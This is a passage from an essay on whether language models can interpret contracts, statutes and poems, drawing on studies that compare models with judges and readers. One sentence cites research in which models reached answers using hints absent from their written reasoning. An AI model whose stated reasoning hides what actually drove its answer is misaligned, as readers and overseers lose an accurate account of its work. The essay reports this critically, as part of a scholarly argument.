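Even a perfectly stable answer might measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare this to estimating the sun's temperature by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. A large, careful survey would give a stable number, but it would measure what cereal buyers believe rather than the sun's temperature.

Supporters often reply that models have learned from a vast amount of ordinary language. Critics object that playing the same texts aloud to a tortoise wouldn't make it an authority on English. But a model, unlike a tortoise, can predict the next word, and a low prediction loss is evidence that it has learned a good deal about usage. This doesn't guarantee that its answer to a particular question draws on that knowledge. In the antonym experiments, models could represent a relation that had little influence on what they wrote. Likewise,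 a model that picks option A may have learned more about divorce petitions than its answer reflects.

Another way to justify the method is to compare models with people. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with an earlier survey of 2,800 English speakers about the meaning of words in statutes. Three of their four ways of questioning the model gave results that differed significantly from the survey. The fourth did better, so choosing carefully how to question the model may help. The comparison still justifies the method only if ordinary speakers are the right standard, and they may not be for a technical contract between two banks.

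Unikowsky's experiment shows how hard it is to choose a standard for measuring Claude's accuracy. Claude agreed with the Supreme Court in 27 of 37 cases (73 per cent), which would be a poor score if the Court were always right. But Unikowsky often found Claude's reasoning more persuasive than the Court's. His judgement may be sound, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use the Court's decisions for this purpose.

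Persuasiveness is now weaker evidence that a writer has done the necessary work. A judge's written opinion is partly a sign that the judge has done that work, just as a good essay is a sign that a student has understood the course. Language models can produce either without doing that work. Grimmelmann and colleagues also cite research in which models reached answers by using hints that did not appear in their written reasoning.

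The authority of a legal decision depends on how it was reached. A valid mathematical proof remains valid even if it came to the mathematician in a dream, but a flawless judicial opinion loses its authority if the judge later admits that a pet octopus chose the winner. Juries give no reasons, and people accept their verdicts because of how juries are chosen and how they deliberate. Several American judges have been sanctioned for deciding matters by coin toss, even though a toss costs little and is unbiased.

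### Precedent and sympathy

An imperfect measuring method can still do better than a judge. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared the two in *Judge AI* (2025), reusing an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The original researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on similar questions. The defendant's character influenced the judges, but precedent made little difference.

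GPT-4o did the opposite. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the law students in the experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a professional judge, but none worked.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on which state's law applied to a car accident, using a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic side.

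Whether this makes GPT-5 the better judge depends on what we expect of judges. People who want like cases treated alike will prefer GPT-5, but those who think judges should soften a rule when it leads to an unjust result may see the judges' departures as part of their job. Some of the judges were also applying a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, so their departures from the expected result are not obviously mistakes.

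These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that models can't apply law consistently. But in the experiments, the models had the facts and the relevant law and had to choose between two outcomes. The trampoline question left much more for the model to fill in, because the model was given only a phrase and asked what it meant.

### Words that nobody meant

Lawyers can ask what the parties to a contract intended, but when a model writes a poem, it is unclear whether anyone intended anything by it. Literary critics debated a similar case long before language models existed.

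In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine a walker who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the next stanza. The walker might suppose that the sea is alive or that somebody is playing a trick, and go on reading. But if the walker decides that the marks are an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, then the marks only look like words. On their view, a text's meaning is what its author intended, so a text without an intention has no meaning to interpret.

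Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, argue by contrast that "Models make words, but people make meaning." They accept that a model's output has no intention behind it, but they draw on a tradition that includes Roland Barthes, who located a text's meaning in the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention. Readers can therefore find meaning in a model's output, including evidence about the culture that produced its training texts. Klein and colleagues warn against then assuming that the model knows something. They also emphasise that meaning depends on place, time and social relations, and that people under oppressive rule have often used guarded words whose meaning outsiders miss.

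In the essay *Technologies of Literature*, Christian Gelder and colleagues point out that people find meaning in the arrangement of the stars and in volcanic eruptions, so it proves little that they also find it in a model's output. They think it is more useful to ask how the output affects its readers and what part it plays in a conversation. Critics have long studied the effects of language, and they can do this without first deciding whether a machine has an inner life.

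Part of this disagreement is about the word "meaning", which can refer to what a writer meant or to what a reader can make of the text. Both senses matter for a letter or a contract. If the customer asks for a complaint letter, reads the draft and posts it, they have adopted the words and can answer for them, so the shop can reasonably ask what they meant even though they didn't choose the phrases. The wave's words have no one to answer for them, so Knapp and Michaels's argument applies most strongly to text that nobody has adopted, such as a summary that goes straight from a model into a database.

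### Readers and machine-made poems

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that readers can't tell AI poetry from human poetry and rate the AI poetry more favourably. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations. They identified the origin correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to mistake the imitations for real poems.

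In the second experiment, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. They generally rated the AI poems higher. But people who had been told a poem was by an AI rated it lower, whoever had written it. These results support part of what each side says about intention. The readers didn't need a real author to enjoy a poem, but their beliefs about the author changed how they judged the same words.

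Gelder and colleagues think the study shows much less than its title suggests. The readers were not experts, and they said the AI poems were easier to understand. A person who reads little poetry may well prefer a clear, conventional poem to one by T. S. Eliot that takes several readings. The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all fifty AI poems and found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in them. Gelder and colleagues also object to treating poetry as the last thing only humans can do. In the nineteenth century, John Clark had already built a wooden machine that composed lines of Latin verse by turning inscribed cylinders.

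The reply about inexpert readers was strong when the model was ChatGPT-3.5, but later evidence has weakened it. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared short passages by trained writers with passages by AI models, all imitating award-winning authors. When the models had only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both style and quality.

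Neither study shows that a model can interpret a poem. A blind comparison can show which passage people prefer, but critics also argue about what a poem means and may persuade readers to value one they first disliked. People who rate a passage after one reading have no time for this, and they may favour writing that offers nothing more on a second reading.

### What a model contributes to a reading

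On one view, models only supply text, and all the interpreting is done by people. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give this view a mathematical form. A person in some situation writes a prompt, the model returns a string of tokens, and the person turns the string into claims about the world. Since people in different situations may write the same prompt, an answer is safe only if it is limited to claims that hold in all of them:

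safe claims = claims justified in situation 1 ∩ claims justified in situation 2 ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "what these sets have in common". Suppose two customers ask, "Is my pot still under guarantee?" One bought it last week and the other three years ago. "Yes" is right only for the first. "The guarantee lasts one year" is correct for both, but each customer has to apply it. The best argument for this view is that a short prompt often leaves out information that would settle its meaning and that only its writer can supply.

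A model may narrow the possible readings of a text before anyone sees its output. Suppose the shop has a model rewrite the guarantee in plain English, and "normal use" becomes "everyday use, including overnight". A customer who sees only the new version never learns that the original could be read differently. Calling this "supplying text" leaves out the most important part, which is that the rewrite ruled out other readings.

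Gelder and colleagues say directly that language models develop interpretations and make judgements, although unfamiliar ones. The plain-English guarantee is a good example. The way models work also gives this view some support, since a model can use one part of a document to settle the sense of another, much as the reader of the guarantee did. The main difficulty for the view comes from the tests on the Famiglio agreement. A model that chooses a date because it comes first in a list is hard to describe as reading the agreement. Razeghi, who reserves understanding for people, calls what models do "artificial interpretation" instead.

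A third view treats a model's output as a suggestion within a process that people lead. Razeghi defends this view, and so do Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. The paper compares a model to someone who comes home to a wet lawn and guesses that it has rained. The guess is useful, but somebody should check whether the sprinkler was on. The paper argues that a model produces plausible explanations without checking them against the world, unless developers connect it to other systems that can. In interpretation, there is often no such fact to check, so readers have to test a reading by returning to the text and hearing other readers' objections.

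The main advantage of this approach is that a suggestion can be useful regardless of how the model produced it. Even Grimmelmann and colleagues would let a judge ask a model for the best argument against a draft opinion. They compare this to tossing a coin to settle a hard decision and noticing which side you hope for, which helps even if the coin is biased.

But the person in charge may not really control the decision. Razeghi cites research on automation bias, in which people accept wrong advice from a machine or fail to check something because the machine didn't prompt them to. A judge might also ask for arguments on both sides and be swayed because the model happened to write one of them better. Razeghi proposes that the system list the sources and assumptions it used, offer competing readings side by side, and link each reading to the passages that support it. This would help readers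 who have time to follow the links, but judges in a court that bought the system to clear a backlog may not have that time.

### Bad judgement, unstable judgement and standing

Arguments against machine judgement often mix three complaints: that models judge badly, that they judge unstably, and that they have no standing to judge. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. Grimmelmann and colleagues give the example of a rule that always favours the party with the longer name, which would be perfectly stable but a terrible way to decide cases. Someone could also judge wisely but have no standing because nobody had appointed them.

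Instability is the easiest problem to test for and the most likely to diminish as models improve. Researchers can swap the names, reorder the options and count how often the answer changes. Claude 3 Opus handled one such swap that smaller models failed, and GPT-5 gave the same legally correct result throughout its test. Some sensitivity will probably remain, because companies design chatbots to adapt to a user's tone and apparent wishes, much of which a court would want the system to ignore.

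Better models could also disprove the claim that language models judge badly, at least where people agree on what a good answer is. Grimmelmann and colleagues think social scientists could readily test whether a model finds common but invalid clauses in rental agreements. For a disputed phrase such as "normal use", researchers can measure how often a model agrees with judges or ordinary speakers, but no measurement can establish that these are the right people to agree with. A model could still change minds here as a good judge does, by giving reasons that withstand scrutiny from people who disagree.

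A model can't acquire standing by scoring higher. Grimmelmann and colleagues take no position on whether a computer could have the moral faculties that judging may require, but they argue that a judgement gets its authority from social practices that people accept, such as appointment, open hearings and the right to appeal. Those practices could change, as they did for trademark surveys, which became acceptable evidence in American courts after experts agreed on methods and opposing lawyers spent years attacking them. Courts still treat the surveys as one kind of evidence among several. If lawyers submitted a model's reading in the same way, the other side could question the choice of model and prompt, which nobody can do when a judge consults a chatbot in private.

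People can also give a system standing by agreeing to it. One company sells businesses an AI arbitrator, Arbitrus.ai, as a cheap way to settle disputes. Its makers tested it on 100 invented disputes and report that it usually resolved them without making up legal authorities. Two companies with lawyers might sensibly choose it. The plant pot's guarantee could also require AI arbitration in its small print, and the customer would then have "agreed" to it by buying the pot. Even if the system interpreted "normal use" more fairly than most judges would, the customer could reasonably ask who would hear a complaint about its decision.
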